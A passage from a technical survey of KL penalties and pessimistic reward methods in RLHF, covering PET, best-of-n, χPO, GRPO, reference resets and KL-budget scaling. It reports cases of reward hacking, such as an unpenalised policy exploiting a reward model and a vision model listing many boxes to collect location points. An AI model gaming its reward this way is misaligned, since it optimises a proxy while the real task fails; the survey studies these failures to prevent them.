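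where best-of-n uses r itself to choose, and κ is the weight of the comparisons. The reference response is there because only differences between scores mean anything. If both responses come from the same policy, a reward model that scores everything equally minimises the first two terms, so the comparisons are what keep the reward informative.

At each step, the program takes a batch of prompts, draws n responses to each from the supervised model, and keeps the one that the current reward model r scores highest. It also draws a reference response. It then adjusts r to lower the score of the kept response relative to the reference response, while fitting a batch of comparisons. Adversarial training of this kind normally needs a second policy that learns to exploit a constantly changing reward model, and the two often fail to converge. Best-of-n needs no such training because no other way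 of choosing among the n draws can give a higher score under r.

Suppose the supervised model gives responses A and B about equally often and C occasionally. People chose A over B 73% of the time, and nobody compared C with anything. An ordinary reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and happens to score C at 3. Whenever C is drawn, best-of-n selects it and PET lowers its score. This doesn't worsen the model's predictions of people's choices, so it continues until C's score equals A's. Best-of-n then mostly selects A, and PET lowers A's score too, but this does worsen the predictions. With κ at 10, the value in Xu's experiments, A's lead over B settles at about 0.76 instead of 1.

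Xu and colleagues also prove that, if the reward model can represent the true reward, best-of-n with the PET reward does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model whose policy the comparisons cover. The proof assumes that the final reward model is the most pessimistic one for the final policy. Minimising the objective doesn't ensure this when two responses tie, as A and C do in the example, where C could be much worse than A. The guarantee also applies only to best-of-n policies with the same n. In the main experiments n was 64, which keeps best-of-n within about 3.2 nats of the policy it samples from. For policies further away, the evidence is experimental.

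### A good policy 114 nats from the reference

Every policy and reward model in the experiments was a 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, and the main task was to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each summary with one written by a person. The supervised model won 25.6% of these comparisons. Best-of-n sampling did better, especially with the PET reward.

| n | Ordinary reward | PET reward |
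|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

With the ordinary reward, the win rate was still rising at n = 128, so over-optimisation had not yet set in. Yet PET helped most at n = 16, so it must have corrected errors that affect ordinary responses as well as those that appear only under hard optimisation. The errors affecting ordinary responses may include a bias towards length. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model favoured long responses and that PET removed most of this bias.

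The central experiment trained policies with PPO against each reward model, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | Penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The second row is a familiar case of reward hacking. The new result is in the last row, where a policy 114 nats from the reference still writes good summaries. With the PET reward, adding the penalty lowered the win rate by almost five points.

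A KL penalty of normal strength would rule out that distant policy. With the coefficient that Xu's team used for PPO, 0.05, the penalty is 5.7 points of reward for a divergence of 114 nats and less than half a point for 9.2 nats. The judge preferred the distant policy's summaries to those of ordinary KL-regularised PPO 57.2% of the time, which is a lead of only 0.29 points under Bradley–Terry. Even with a perfect reward model, the penalty would lower the better policy's score by more than five points relative to the other's. The better policy would score higher only with a coefficient below about 0.003, which would give little protection against the errors that ruined the result in the second row.

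A policy can diverge from the reference by 114 nats and still write good text. If a policy always gives the same summary of a post, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that summary's reference probability. For a summary of 50 tokens, 114 nats corresponds to a reference probability of about 10% per token, on geometric average. The wording would be unusual but could be good. The reference may spread its probability over a vast number of acceptable summaries, so a policy that always gives one of them can have a large divergence without being any worse.

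### How strong the evidence is

The unpenalised PET policy beat KL-regularised PPO by only 0.6 points against human summaries. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training with a second random seed, PET averaged 41.4% and PPO 40.5%. PET's 57.2% win rate in direct comparison with PPO is better evidence of an improvement, since it was similar in the second run. But against DPO, whose loss is derived from the KL-regularised objective, PET won just 51.2% of direct comparisons on average.

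The two penalised runs ended at similar distances from the reference, but the policy trained on the PET reward had a lower win rate, 36.0% against 40.2%. Part of PET's gain from removing the penalty may therefore have only made up for this deficit. The deficit is hard to reconcile with the best-of-n results, where the PET reward was better close to the reference. With small models, one judge and few runs, a difference of four points may not mean much.

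A second task was to continue an IMDB film review so that it sounded positive. The language model that labelled the training comparisons also scored the results, so the true reward was known exactly. The team used about a quarter of the usual amount of data. The table gives the results of the first run on both tasks, including two variants of DPO, one based on chi-squared divergence.

| Method | Summaries: win rate | Reviews: positive sentiment |
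|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 25.6% | 89.6% |
| Best-of-64, ordinary reward | 32.0% | 90.7% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0% |
| RPO (pessimistic DPO) | 34.0% | 93.5% |
| χPO (chi-squared DPO) | 39.2% | 92.8% |
| PPO with PET reward, no penalty | 40.8% | 98.3% |

PET's win over KL-regularised PPO on reviews, 98.3% to 91.8%, is less clear than it looks. PET averaged 96.1% over two seeds, so the second run scored about 93.9%, below DPO's 95.0%. The task also favours policies that move far from the reference, because the score measures only sentiment, and a policy that praised every film in the same words could do very well.

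These experiments show that the penalty can exclude good policies and that a different form of pessimism can make some of them safe to reach, but not that the excluded policies are much better than the ones the penalty allows.

### Rewards that a program can check

Much more evidence on removing the penalty comes from mathematics and other tasks where a program checks the answer. Such checking weakens the case for pessimism in those tasks.

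*DAPO* (2025), a public recipe for training reasoning models from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits the KL term. The paper argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. This argument is not based on the accuracy of the reward. The recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from nearly 0% to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. However, the paper attributes the improvement to other techniques, which it adds one at a time, and never tests the KL term separately.

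Suppose a model learns to solve every problem by reasoning slightly differently from the reference model throughout, diverging from it by 0.1 nats per token. Over 300 tokens that adds up to 30 nats, and with β at 0.04 the penalty is 1.2 points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, the penalised objective ranks this model below one that stays at the reference and gets everything wrong. The reward is exact here, so the penalty excludes a perfect policy without protecting against any error in the reward.

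### Better mathematics, worse facts

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what a model loses when it is trained without the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics with three algorithms, including GRPO and the related GSPO. They tested the models on new problems from the same source (MATH) and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also measured calibration on TruthfulQA by sampling ten answers to each question and treating the share that agreed as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is ideal. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The MATH column counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

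| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| GRPO, skewed penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| GSPO, no penalty | 70.1% | 30.4% | 0.260 |
| GSPO, KL penalty | 59.0% | 46.9% | 0.131 |
| GSPO, skewed penalty | 69.3% | 45.9% | 0.139 |

The KL penalty lowered the mathematics score by about ten points but prevented almost all of the damage to factual accuracy. The larger 7-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off. GRPO also reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions, from 37% to 25% without the penalty but only to 35% with it.

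Li and colleagues blame these losses on the way GRPO spreads the reward for the final answer over the whole response. If the answer is right, GRPO makes every token more probable, including those in faulty steps that didn't change the answer. If it is wrong, GRPO makes every token less probable, including those in sound steps and ordinary grammar. Reward errors that grow with distance can't explain the losses, because the training reward was a check of the final answer.

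To separate the two effects, some models were trained only on right answers and others only on wrong ones. Without a penalty, training on right answers raised the MATH score to 50% but lowered TruthfulQA to 38% and made the model overconfident. Training on wrong answers lowered MATH to 29% and TruthfulQA to 31%, and left the model unsure even of answers it got right. With the penalty, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40% on MATH and 42% on TruthfulQA, so the penalty prevented most of the forgetting. This fits better with the view that the penalty preserves earlier skills than with the view that it acts as pessimism.

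The "skewed" penalty in the table is the team's proposed remedy. It replaces the reference probability in the log ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference:

log [π / (απ + (1 − α)π_ref)].

Because the mixture contains a share α of the policy, this ratio cannot exceed log(1/α). With α at 0.8, the limit is 0.22 nats per token, whereas the ordinary log ratio is 13.8 for a token that the policy always gives and the reference gives once in a million times. The skewed penalty therefore hardly restrains a token that the policy has come to favour strongly, but still discourages dropping tokens that the reference gives. In these experiments it kept most of the gains in mathematics and most of the factual accuracy.

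### When the penalty makes no difference, and when it helps

Other experiments found smaller effects or the opposite effect. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO and averaged its accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. The average rose from 41.5% before training to 53.4% with a KL penalty and 54.0% without one. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, one-fortieth of the one in *CARE-RFT*, which may be why the penalty lowered accuracy so little.

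Han and colleagues repeated the test after adding a bonus to the checker's reward. The bonus is larger when the model assigns its answer a much higher probability with the question than without it, which tends to favour short, relevant answers. With this reward, removing the penalty lowered average accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3% and made answers slightly shorter. This is what we would expect if the penalty works as pessimism, because the bonus, unlike the checker's verdict, is only a proxy for quality. But a difference of less than a point between single runs could easily be due to chance.

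The penalty mattered much more in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which trained small Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms. Without a penalty, training easily collapsed and the model stopped following the required answer format. A coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that setting, a divergence of 100 nats incurs a penalty of only 0.01 points, so the penalty can't have worked by discouraging distant policies in general. The choice of estimator may explain the effect. The paper puts k3 in the loss, and the resulting swapped divergence is large when a policy abandons something the reference does regularly, such as closing its answer properly.

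A KL penalty improved the final result in *SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model to list the relevant objects in an image before answering a question about it. On CV-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, the model scored 73.7% with the penalty and 71.9% without it. The whole advantage came from questions about depth and distance in three dimensions, where the scores were 76.3% and 72.5%. On two-dimensional questions, the two versions were practically equal. A chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient, 0.01, did worst at 68.9%, but equal coefficients don't make the two penalties equally strong.

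In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tracked how the effect changed while training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, another small vision model. Without the penalty, the model learned faster on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, and was ahead for most of the run. Its score then began to decline, while the penalised model's score kept rising. The penalised model was also more stable and did better on general tests of image understanding. Removing the penalty would therefore have looked better in a short experiment, or in one that tested only reasoning.

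Their remedy is to vary the penalty with the difficulty of the question. For each question, the model gives several answers, and d is the share that are wrong. The penalty on a correct answer is then multiplied by

1 − exp(e × (d − 1)),

where e is 2.718. If half of the answers are wrong, this factor is 0.74, and if nine in ten are wrong, it is 0.24. Wrong answers keep the full penalty. The finished model, which also had an extra penalty on long wrong answers, improved on its starting point from 57.8% to 66.2% on MathVista and from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar, a general test. So it was possible to improve reasoning without giving up general skills, though these totals don't isolate the contribution of the adjusted KL penalty.

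### How the base model affects the cost

A theoretical study, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain why the results differ so much. It reduces planning to finding a path between two points in a network. A small transformer learns first from example paths, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each valid path. Without a KL penalty, it can find a valid path for every pair of points in the training set, but the variety of its paths declines throughout training, even after it has stopped making mistakes.

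Variety keeps falling even though all the paths earn the same reward, because each update raises the probability of whichever paths the model has just sampled. If chance favours one path in one batch, the model is more likely to sample that path in the next. These fluctuations don't cancel out, because a path whose probability has fallen almost to zero is hardly ever sampled again and so can't recover.

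A KL penalty counters this drift by pulling the model back towards its original mixture of paths. That mixture includes invalid paths, so the penalty can also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps the model generalise if the base model is reasonably capable, but that it sometimes lowers accuracy.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why the base model matters. If the base model is right with probability p, and a right answer earns one point, the optimal policy is right with probability

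p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β at 0.2, if the base model is right half the time, the optimal policy is right 99% of the time and keeps all the variety of the base model's right answers. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the optimal policy reaches only 60%, and if it is right one time in a thousand, 13%. The same penalty can therefore be harmless on easy problems and severely limit accuracy on hard ones. This fits *DAPO*, which dropped the penalty when training a model that started near zero on its main test.

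However, with β at 0.04, as in *CARE-RFT*, the formula implies that even a problem the base model solves once in a million attempts should end up with a success rate close to 100%, yet the penalty lowered the score by ten points. The formula assumes that training can raise the probability of right answers without changing anything else. For a base model that is right half the time, restricting it to its right answers would add only 0.7 nats to the KL divergence. But a real model can't identify in advance which of its attempts will be right, so it has to change how it reasons, which can take it much further from the reference than the improvement strictly requires. The penalty then excludes the good policies that training can reach, even though equally good policies exist, in principle, much closer to the reference.

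### From checked answers to learned rewards

Any accuracy lost because of the penalty is a real loss when a reliable checker measures it, but with a learned reward model, moving further from the reference policy may raise only the proxy score, as it did with Xu's ordinary reward model. Experience with mathematics is therefore weak evidence that RLHF can do without the penalty.

The two remedies are also riskier with a learned reward. The skewed penalty is weaker on tokens that the reference rarely gives but the policy has come to favour, and *APO* relaxes the penalty when few of the model's answers earn the reward. A rare answer is a valuable discovery if a checker has confirmed that it is right, but its rarity is a reason for suspicion if the only evidence for it is a high score from a reward model. With α at 0.8, the skewed log ratio of a 50-token response cannot exceed about 11 nats, however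 improbable the response is under the reference, so at β = 0.04 a reward overestimate of half a point would outweigh the penalty.

The line between checked and learned rewards isn't sharp, because a program may check something that only stands in for the real goal. In *SpatialThinker*, the first version of the reward gave points for locating objects accurately. The model learned to list large numbers of boxes so that some would match, and accuracy on validation questions fell from 74.9% to 23.7%. Batra and colleagues solved this by penalising answers that listed too many objects and giving points for location only if the final answer was right. Liao's models sometimes left out the observations section of an answer and included an empty thoughts section. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, some answers just repeated the section markers, despite the tiny KL penalty that had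 prevented collapse.

The evidence on forgetting, calibration and variety should apply to RLHF better than the evidence on accuracy. These problems occurred even when the reward scored every final answer correctly, so a more accurate or more pessimistic reward model would not necessarily prevent them. PET lowers the scores of doubtful summaries, but nothing in its objective preserves abilities that summarising doesn't require.

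## How strong the penalty should be

Raising β protects the policy from errors in the reward model, and lowering it lets the policy reach good responses that the reference rarely gives. A developer usually picks one β for a whole run, but in some problems every value is bad because the penalty is too weak for some responses and too strong for others.

### Two equally rare responses

Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a common response with a reward of 0, and gives each of two rare responses with probability one in a million. The reward model scores both rare responses at 1, but the true reward is 1 for the first and −3 for the second. The KL-optimal policy depends only on reference probability, score and β, so it gives both rare responses the same probability at every β.

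| β | Probability of each rare response | True reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | −0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | −0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 49.9% | −1.0 | 13.1 |

A larger β prevents the harm, but it also suppresses the good response. The best β is infinite, which leaves the policy at the reference with a reward of about 0, while a policy that always gave the good response would get 1.

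If the bad response had a true reward of −0.5 instead of −3, the two rare responses would average 0.25, and the best β would be close to zero. The policy would then give the bad response half the time. The right β therefore depends on the average true reward of responses with the same score and reference probability, which nobody knows before training. A chi-squared penalty has the same limitation because it also uses only those two quantities. A method needs other information to distinguish the two responses, such as how closely each one resembles the responses that people compared.

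### A bandit problem with too little data

No offline method could be sure of finding the good response in that example if the comparisons included neither rare response. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues) gives an example in which the data do support a reasonable choice and the KL penalty can still miss it. The example has one prompt, four possible responses and n comparisons, and the true reward function is one of two candidates.

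| Response | Reference probability | Reward, first candidate | Reward, second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble 1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

Each comparison uses two responses drawn from the reference. The chance that neither gamble appears in any comparison is (1 − 1/n)²ⁿ, or about 14%. In that case both candidate reward models fit the data equally well, and the fitted one may be wrong. No algorithm can then determine which gamble is good, but an algorithm that chooses the safe response, which the reference gives half the time, earns 0.5.

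Suppose n is 1,000, the first candidate is true and the reward model has learned the second. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results.

| β | Safe response | Gamble 2 (wrong) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0.14 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.43 |
| 0.07 | 44% | 56% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |

A large β makes the policy put too much probability on the useless response, while a small β makes it take the wrong gamble. The policy shifts from one error to the other over a narrow range of β, and below β = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here, it takes the wrong gamble more often than it gives the safe response. The example is about DPO, but the same numbers hold for RLHF, because DPO restricted to these two reward functions amounts to fitting a reward model and applying the KL formula.

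Below that threshold, every response in the dataset also becomes less likely than under the reference. At β = 0.07, the probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 44% and that of the useless one falls to nearly zero, because probability has moved to a response that nobody compared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues point out that this matches a known oddity of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses.

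In this simple version, a β of 0.14 does fairly well. The claim that no β works rests on a fuller construction in the same paper, in which any β above the threshold is too conservative. For example, a second prompt could have two responses that the reference gives equally often, one better than the other by 0.09, both scored correctly by the reward model. Any β above 0.072 then gives the worse response at least 22% of the time, which loses about 0.02 in average reward. With a million comparisons, a thousand times more data, the threshold falls only to 0.036, and a similar prompt with half the reward gap still loses 0.01.

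The chi-squared version of DPO can use a β proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the probability of the wrong gamble at or below roughly 1/√n. Its shortfall relative to the safe response shrinks at the same rate, so a thousand times more data reduces it by a factor of about 32. When Huang, Zhan and colleagues plotted both methods on the fuller construction, each with its best β, DPO's shortfall shrank exponentially more slowly.

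### A budget that grows with the data

The bandit example suggests that more comparisons justify a smaller β, but only slightly smaller. A scaling law that Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026 leads to a similar conclusion for KL budgets. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response suitable with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the reference policy picks among suitable responses without regard to reward. If a policy stays within K nats of the reference, its gain in average true reward is at most

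σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget limits the gain when K is the smaller term; otherwise the data does. Each limit has its own short proof.

For the KL limit, the reward of a response chosen by the reference is normally distributed, because the choice has nothing to do with reward. The inequality that earlier gave a lower bound on true reward, applied here to the reward itself, shows that for any positive t

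gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons include at most 2M different responses. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, since the data contain no information about it. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, so even a policy that always chose the best of them would gain no more than the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

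To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K of the suitable ones at random and returns the highest-ranked, much as best-of-n sampling does. If the labels are noisy, it ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won. For large K and M, the gain is nearly

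σ √(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

When the dataset is very large, the square root of M roughly halves the logarithm, so the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

In practice, the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, and a tenfold increase adds 2.3. For best-of-n, doubling the data justifies doubling n. In PPO, a team could enforce the budget with an adaptive controller like Ziegler's, or convert it into a fixed β. If the reward model's scores on the reference policy's responses are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2β²). Raising the budget from 5 to 10 nats then requires lowering β from 0.32 to 0.22 and, by the log(pM) rule, collecting about 150 times as much data.

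The rule determines how fast the budget should grow, but not its starting size. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, at most 8.7 nats can be useful, while the construction guarantees a benefit from only about 2.0. The value of p describes how much the comparisons for some prompts reveal about others, and nobody knows it for a real dataset.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labelled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They used each proxy for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Reweighting the same responses by the KL formula gave almost identical results.

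The data clearly rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy, a line in √M accounted for 80% of the variation and a line in M for 57%. The data do less to separate √(log M) from log M, because the two have nearly the same shape over this range. In the same test, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation and log M for 99.0%. When the team made the labels noisy, so that a third of them disagreed with the gold ranking, the fit fell to about 95% or 96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

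These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. The theorem also doesn't explain why a larger budget would do harm. The proxy in its proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score. With such a proxy, going beyond the limit brings no benefit but does no harm. A real reward model overrates some unfamiliar responses, and the law doesn't describe how quickly quality falls once a policy starts producing them.

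The experiment also only selected or reweighted responses that the reference had already written. When a policy is trained by PPO or DPO, much of its KL divergence from the reference comes from changes that don't affect quality. Xu's policy wrote good summaries 114 nats from the reference, and under this rule, raising the budget from 10 nats to 114 would take e¹⁰⁴ times as many comparisons. The rule is therefore better suited to choosing n than to setting an absolute KL limit for PPO. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences, trained policies and rewards that are not normally distributed to future work. The gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four prompts they examined.

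### Moving the reference during training

Another way to avoid choosing between a strong and a weak penalty is to keep β fairly large and update the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. Its remedy is to periodically reset the reference to the current policy and restart the optimiser. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so the policy can keep changing.

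Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why this can work better than a small β with a fixed reference. To come within 0.01 of the highest possible reward, a fixed penalty generally needs a β on the order of 0.01. With a penalty this weak, ordinary policy-gradient training can fail even if the reward is exact, because it strengthens common, fairly good responses faster than a rarer, better one. The best response can almost vanish while the average reward rises, and the policy then samples it so rarely that it gets almost no signal to restore it. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet the number of training steps needed grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall from the highest reward shrinks.

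With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, reliable improvement. Let C be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability of giving a best response. If every round reaches its optimum, the shortfall after t rounds is at most

β log C / t.

When C is 6 and β is 1, the shortfall falls below 0.1 after 18 rounds. A single round would need a β of 0.056 to give the same guarantee. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also allow for small errors in each round. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the exponential slowdown for a simple class of policies.

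All of this assumes the reward is exact. Running k rounds has the same optimum as a single run at β/k, so if the reward model is wrong, resets lead just as reliably to the highest proxy reward. In the example with two rare responses, a run at β = 0.1 produces each of them 2.1% of the time. One reset and a second round at the same β raise this to 49.9%, and true reward falls from −0.04 to −1.0. The divergence from the current reference is 0.4 nats after the first round and 3.2 after the second, but by then the policy is 13.1 nats from the original model. A team that resets the reference should therefore keep measuring the divergence from the original model.

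For this reason, *What Broke & Why* supports resetting the reference every hundred steps or so only for algorithms designed around resets. Otherwise, it suggests keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping earlier. It describes runs in which task reward rises steadily while the KL divergence from the frozen reference keeps growing and held-out test results fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a β of at least 0.001.

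The experimental evidence for moving references is mixed. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to DPO and similar methods. They either copied the policy into the reference at intervals or blended some of the policy's parameters into it at every step. Their explanation for why this might help starts from the problem seen in the bandit example, where preferred and rejected responses both lose probability. DPO's loss flattens once the policy favours the preferred response by a wide margin, which leaves little gradient to reverse the decline. Copying the policy into the reference resets the margin to zero, so the comparisons affect training again.

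With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, copying the current policy into the reference every 32 steps raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO and from 14.4% to 28.1% for IPO, though the figures for the fixed references came from another paper with the same set-up. In a separate test on dialogue, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and plotted quality against KL divergence from the original model. Fixed and moving references did about equally well at small divergences. At larger ones, the policies with moving references scored higher for the same divergence and reached a higher peak, though GPT-4 was the only judge.

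The gains were less consistent on narrower tasks. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained by DPO with a blended reference lost more comparisons than it won against one trained by ordinary DPO, in both dialogue and summarisation. Ackermann's team found that using a moving reference with DPO on summaries changed the win rates of four models by less than two points, up or down. But resets helped three of the same four models considerably under GRPO.

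A moving reference can also serve only to limit how fast the model changes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reward correct mathematical answers less when the reasoning is longer. The model could then suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalise KL divergence from a reference refreshed at intervals. Their Qwen2.5-7B model kept its accuracy of 91% on school mathematics, while its average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170. A program checked the answers, so there was no reward model whose errors the penalty had to guard against.

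With a learned reward, it is safest to move the reference only when people also provide new judgements. *BPO* (2024) argues that the reference should be whichever model produced the latest preference data. This restores the link between the reference and the data, which the pessimism argument depends on. In the example with two rare responses, people would almost never see either one in samples from the original model. After one round at β = 0.1, a thousand samples would contain about 21 of each. People could then compare them, and a retrained reward model could learn which one is bad before the next round made both common.

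## Other ways to be pessimistic about rewards

A KL penalty discounts a response according to how much more often the policy gives it than the reference does. If this ratio measured uncertainty about rewards well, a stricter distance or a direct estimate of the uncertainty should improve little on it. Researchers have tried both, and the clearest gain so far is that training is less sensitive to badly chosen settings. There is less evidence that the resulting policies beat those from a well-tuned KL penalty.

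### A one-line change to DPO

Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, is the algorithm that Huang, Zhan and colleagues built on their criticism of KL. Let z be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. DPO fits people's choices with the margin β log z for the preferred response minus β log z for the rejected one. χPO replaces log z with

φ(z) = z + log z

and otherwise changes only one thing, which is to clip very large margins. When z is well below 1, the logarithm dominates and the two methods behave alike. When z is large, the first term dominates, and a small increase in z is enough to produce a large margin. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, β is 0.1, and the policy gives the rejected response as often as the reference does. If the preferred response is rare enough to leave room, DPO fits this choice best by making it 22,000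 times as likely as under the reference. χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely.

χPO keeps the logarithm because the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. The derivation of DPO requires working back from the policy to each response's reward, which is impossible when the response has zero probability. The logarithm comes from adding a KL term, which keeps every probability positive. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any positive weight on that term. So χPO still contains a KL penalty, but its pessimism comes from the chi-squared part.

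Like DPO's loss, the new loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't by itself stop the policy from moving probability to responses that nobody compared. The guarantee excludes this case because it requires that the implied rewards of any two responses, including ones outside the dataset, differ by a limited amount.

The team tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

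| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and there the difference between DPO and χPO is well within the noise. In every other row DPO does much worse, and at the smaller β its performance collapses. But χPO also moved less far from the reference at the same β, so comparing the methods at equal β partly compares a strong penalty with a weak one. DPO might have avoided such a large decline over four passes at a larger β, but the table includes none above 0.05. χPO also lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05, so it can over-optimise too.

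Other tests show no clear advantage for χPO. In Xu's experiments on summaries, χPO and DPO scored within half a point of each other. In *SpatialThinker*, a chi-squared penalty did worse than KL, though the paper did not match the strengths of the two penalties. χPO may therefore add little for a developer who can tune β and stop early, but it would be much safer for one who has to guess β and when to stop.

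Huang, Zhan and colleagues also examined a more common remedy, which adds a supervised loss to DPO so that the policy keeps imitating good answers. This method fails on the same kind of bandit problem as plain DPO. Earlier proofs that it works assume that any blend of two policies is also a policy the model can represent, which is unrealistic for a neural network.

Their guarantee for χPO depends on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a single true reward. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. The team proves that good coverage of that one policy isn't enough to find it, by constructing two problems that no algorithm can reliably tell apart, however many comparisons it has. A version of χPO that plays against itself still has a guarantee, but only if the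 data also cover a good reply to every rival policy.

### Pessimistic sampling

Best-of-n has a related problem, since n determines both how many good responses it finds and how hard it exploits the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang, Block and colleagues, separates the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It samples from the optimal policy under a pure chi-squared penalty, without any training and without a KL term:

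1. Draw N responses from the reference and score them.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over those responses is 1. This average estimates the total probability, so λ normalises the policy.
3. Draw up to N fresh responses one at a time. Accept each with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), scaled so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted.
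4. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw from the reference if none was accepted.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and the reference gives a response scored 1 a tenth of the time and responses scored 0.5 the rest of the time. Then λ is 0.45. The algorithm always accepts the high-scoring response and accepts the others 9% of the time, so the high-scoring response makes up 55% of the output. If that response occurs only once in a million draws, λ is 0.4 and its share of the output is six in a million. A larger N makes the estimate of λ more accurate but doesn't otherwise change these figures. Best-of-N with a million draws would return the one-in-a-million response 63% of the time.

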